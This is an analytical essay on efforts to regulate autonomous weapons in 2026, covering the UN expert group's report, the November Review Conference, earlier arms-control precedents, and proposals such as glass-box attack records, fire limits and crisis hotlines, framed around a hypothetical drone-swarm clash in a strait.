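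### What the experts agreed

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report's elements define autonomous weapons, affirm that the laws of war apply to them, and require human judgement and control to keep attacks lawful. They also cover accountability and measures to reduce risk, which rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances.

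The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 included a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that states could not use lawfully. The chair dropped it in the final week to reach consensus. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike. The manufacturing paragraph was more relevant than that requirement to the 2015 letter, whose signatories wanted to stop a race to build autonomous weapons.

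These elements would do little about the crisis over the strait, even if every state obeyed them. The swarms there shoot at armed drones and a warship, with no civilians nearby, so they could start a war without breaking the rules that protect civilians. Türkiye also said it reads the text as allowing autonomous functions that a person has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. Both governments in the strait gave their swarms that authority.

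The requirement to understand a weapon's effects is more promising. Nobody can reliably predict how a swarm will behave against an enemy swarm whose software its owner has never seen, so a strict reading might rule out both swarms. A government could answer that it understands its own swarm well enough and cannot be responsible for the enemy's.

The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature. These rules would protect civilians and soldiers from being targeted by machines. But drones and frigates are both military by nature, so the clash over the strait could still happen.

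### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The majority was seven votes larger than the year before, but a committee vote could not give a mandate to the CCW, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

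Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Review Conference open negotiations on binding rules. They wanted a treaty within a year, and Human Rights Watch and other campaigners also asked for a one-year mandate. The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda before noon because it objected to the role that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, would play in the debate. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites a news agency report that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session and that no other state supported it. A diplomat quoted in Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) said that by the last scheduled day only one delegation still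 actively opposed opening negotiations, but did not name it.

The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The expert group received a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and it is to recommend in 2028 whether that instrument should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The new mandate is still a modest advance, because the group can now work on an instrument instead of only on elements for one. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply existing rules.

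Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", as quoted by Anews. The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It said an opportunity had been missed but "the imperative to act remains". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

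About 100 states favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing The Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among states that preferred a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

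China's position is also unclear. It abstained in October, but a month later The Guardian counted it among states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. If a protocol used China's narrow 2022 definition of an unacceptable weapon, China could sign it and give up very little.

Supporters of a treaty could try to get round the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that a majority of the CCW's parties, meaning at least 65, can convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. By August, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, only one more than the minimum, and some of them may not want to call a conference against the opposition of the United States and Russia. The General Assembly is another possible forum. States have also worked outside the CCW before. In 2008 they wrote a separate treaty against cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia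 and China have not joined it.

A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might serve the 2015 letter's aims reasonably well. It could discourage manufacturers and investors, keep the weapons out of many arsenals, and so reduce the number that reach militias. It would do much less to prevent a flash war, because the rivals most likely to fight one include states that voted against the October resolution or abstained.

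### Whether earlier bans are a guide

The letter's signatories cited scientists' support for treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space, but those bans have a mixed record.

| Ban | Means of checking | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (use in 1925, possession in 1993) | Inspectors visit factories and stockpiles under the 1993 treaty | Iraq used gas in the 1980s, and Syria used it after joining the 1993 treaty. States have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared |
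| Nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | No inspections | No known breach, though the United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites |
| Biological weapons (1972) | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme after signing |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | No inspections | No army is known to have used them on a large scale |

Armies could do without most of these weapons. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. Missiles on land and in submarines can deliver nuclear warheads more conveniently than satellites can. Gas is unreliable in wind and much less effective against troops with masks, and it invites retaliation in kind. The Soviet programme shows that a government may pursue a banned weapon if it decides the weapon is useful after all and nobody can inspect its laboratories.

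Autonomous weapons are harder to give up than blinding lasers because armies facing jamming, like Ukraine's, need drones that can guide themselves. States also banned the lasers before armies relied on them, whereas the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality".

The laser treaty is still a useful precedent in one respect, because the United States, Russia and China all accepted it under the same CCW consensus rule that weakened the November mandate. It succeeded partly because it is narrow, prohibiting only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and letting armies keep their laser rangefinders and targeting beams. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be similarly narrow, and most advanced forces could probably do without such weapons. But the CCW has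 not restricted another type of weapon for 30 years; its 2003 protocol deals with clearing up explosives after a war.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent for giving leaders more time than those in the letter, none of which had that purpose. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Some American missiles in West Germany could have hit Soviet targets in about ten minutes, so removing them gave Soviet leaders more warning. Inspectors could watch crews destroy the missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. While it lasted, it worked by removing fast weapons that inspectors could count, a method that cannot be applied to a swarm's reaction time.

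### Inspecting software

A piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same motors, camera and processor and differ only in their software. The expert group's definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", and the chair explained that the weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter. This makes it harder for a state to escape the rules by calling a weapon defensive or claiming that a pilot normally controls it. But an inspector still has to find out what the weapon can do, and a software update can quickly change that.

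The main difficulty in inspecting drones for forbidden software is how easily a state can replace the software, rather than how many drones there are. If a state has 10,000 drones and has put forbidden software on 5% of them, an inspector who tests 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The same method would work for chemical shells, which would still contain the chemical a week later. With drones, the state could load permitted software on all 10,000 before the inspection and restore the forbidden software the next morning.

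Reading the program would not settle the matter either, because much of a modern system's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, and an inspector cannot simply read them to see when the system will fire. Rivals are also unlikely to show each other their software, and Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

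### Records in a glass box

Altmann and Sauer suggest checking human control after an attack instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. States would keep a "glass box" record of each attack, like an aircraft's flight recorder, as evidence that a person had controlled it. If another state alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the accused state could show the record to an international body.

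Cryptography could guard against later tampering. The state would run each record through a public formula that produces a short code, and deposit only the code with the international body. Changing one pixel of the video would change the code, but nobody could reconstruct the video from the code. The state would therefore reveal no secrets unless an investigation required the record itself.

The code cannot show that the original record was genuine. A dishonest government could add a fake approval before depositing the code, or leave out an attack. To detect the omission, investigators would have to link the wreckage to its owner, and the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya shows that wreckage may reveal little. The record could also prove that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer had thought about the decision. For example, the 20-second reviews that Israeli sources described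 would produce valid records of human approval.

The times in the record would help with this last problem. If one operator approved 100 attacks in a minute, each approval took 0.6 seconds on average, and investigators could reasonably conclude that the operator had not examined the targets. A treaty could set a minimum review time, at least for attacks on roads, buildings and people, where the attacker can usually wait. It could hardly require one for a ship defending itself against a missile.

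Glass boxes would not slow the exchange over the strait, because investigators would not see the records until days or weeks later. The records might help the governments afterwards, if the drones transmitted their data before they sank. The first swarm's owner could then find the swerve in its records and realise that the other side had not attacked first, though it might not admit this to the enemy.

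### Limits and pauses built into the weapons

A government can change how its own weapons respond without waiting for a treaty or inspectors. It could, for example, order a swarm to hold fire after an ambiguous move and shoot only if fired at. This rule would have prevented the clash in the strait even if only the side that misread the swerve had adopted it.

Holding fire is risky if the move really is an attack. Let *L* be what the state loses by waiting during a real attack, and *W* what it loses through an unwanted clash. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, shooting first makes sense only when

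*pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

At the Pentagon's average price of about $2,900, a hundred small drones cost $290,000. If an unwanted clash would lose the state a $290 million frigate, and waiting risks only the drones, the state should not shoot until it is 99.9% sure that it is under attack. If the frigate depends on the swarm for its defence, waiting also risks the frigate, and the threshold falls to about 50%. A state can afford to lose cheap, unmanned weapons while it waits, but only if it does not rely on them to protect something far more valuable. The calculation leaves out the lives of the frigate's crew and the danger of a wider war, which would add to the possible losses from both shooting and waiting.

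Keeping the swarms apart can add a delay that the software does not provide. If they stayed 60 km apart, one attacking at 50 metres per second would take 20 minutes to reach the other, provided the other held its position. That is longer than the first reports took to reach the capitals. If both advanced at that speed, they would meet in ten minutes. A missile at 900 metres per second would cover the same distance in 67 seconds. An agreed zone without armed drones would therefore help against slow swarms and much less against fast missiles. Each side could at least use its own radar to check whether the other was respecting the zone.

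Time limits on a weapon's authority to attack can prevent it from fighting on after a ceasefire, but they don't prevent escalation within minutes. If the submersible in Leys's scenario had lost its authority to attack after two days without contact, it would not have sunk the Chinese cruiser during the ceasefire. The clash over the strait takes two minutes, so no time limit long enough to be useful on patrol would affect it.

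Restricting the targets could do more. Both governments could let their software fire automatically at unmanned objects but require a person to approve any shot at a crewed ship or aircraft. The swarms might still destroy each other, but they would not set the frigate on fire. Since Lin-Greenberg's teams recommended strikes only after losing a crew, this limit might well decide whether the incident led to a war. It would work only if sensors could tell crewed ships and aircraft from unmanned ones. It would also tempt each side to launch its drones from crewed ships, which the enemy's software could not attack without a person's approval.

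A military circuit breaker would stop automatic fire after a set amount of fighting until an officer allowed it to resume. In the earlier 10% spiral, which used up about 182 drones in two minutes, a limit of ten drones per swarm would stop both sides in about 45 seconds, after they had used at most 20 drones. The Chicago exchange's pause in 2010 worked similarly.

An enemy that knew the limit could exploit it by sending ten decoys and then attacking once the guns stopped firing. Keeping the limit secret would make this harder, but a secret limit cannot reassure the enemy. The best compromise may be to exempt fire at missiles heading directly for a ship and apply the limit to everything else, particularly fire at the enemy's launchers. The crew could still defend itself during the pause, and the exchange could not spread to the frigate or coastal bases without an officer's approval.

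### Hotlines and rules for encounters

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline is much too slow to stop a fight between two drone swarms, which would be over before either leader picked up the telephone. It could still prevent a wider war if the leaders agreed to hold back their other forces while they found out what had happened.

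A hotline also fails if the other side does not answer. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Political leaders may refuse to talk to show anger, so a direct line between the officers who command the opposing swarms might be more useful. They could exchange a simple message, such as an order to turn back, faster than their governments could prepare a call.

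Rules for encounters could make some of these calls unnecessary. By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were regularly harassing each other, and some had collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, to keep clear of formations, and to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby. They also met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not reduce either fleet, which helps explain why both navies accepted it.

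Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. In the strait, such an agreement might set a minimum distance between swarms, require notice of exercises, and provide a radio signal that means "avoiding a collision". The first swarm's software could then have treated the swerve as harmless. An attacker could misuse the signal, but only once or twice before everyone stopped believing it, so it would be more trustworthy on an ordinary patrol than on the eve of a war.

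The 1972 agreement left much to the judgement of captains, who could recognise reckless behaviour, but programmers would need exact distances and angles. Rivals would also have to tell each other something about how their weapons react, and to keep an advantage they might disclose too little for the agreement to work. The annual meetings could still be useful. Each side could learn which of its ordinary manoeuvres the other's machines had classified as threats, which is very hard to discover by testing a swarm at home.

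### Nuclear pledges and the US–China channel

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement would not have affected the first fifteen minutes of the strait crisis, which involved only conventional weapons. It would matter if one side later came to fear for its nuclear forces, because neither side should then have a machine ready to launch nuclear weapons without a president's order.

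The statement is not a treaty, and neither government can check whether the other is complying, though leaders who want to stay in control have their own reasons to comply. It also leaves out Russia, whose Soviet predecessor built Perimeter. It does not give leaders more time to decide or require a second source for the warning.

Governments could make a stronger pledge by also promising never to launch unless two independent kinds of sensor had detected the attack. American officers checked the warning in this way during the false alarm of 3 June 1980. Rivals could not verify this promise either, but each country would gain from keeping it even if the other did not.

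On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. At the Geneva conference in November, American delegates said Trump and Xi had met again and discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3.

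Like a hotline, the channel could not interrupt a two-minute exchange. It might help in the next few hours if it covers military accidents and reaches the officers who have the swarm's data. One government could then tell the other that its software had misread a turn, and send the recording. The second government would have to decide whether this was an honest explanation or an excuse for a surprise attack. It would be more likely to believe the explanation if the two sides had already used the channel to report minor accidents that hurt nobody.
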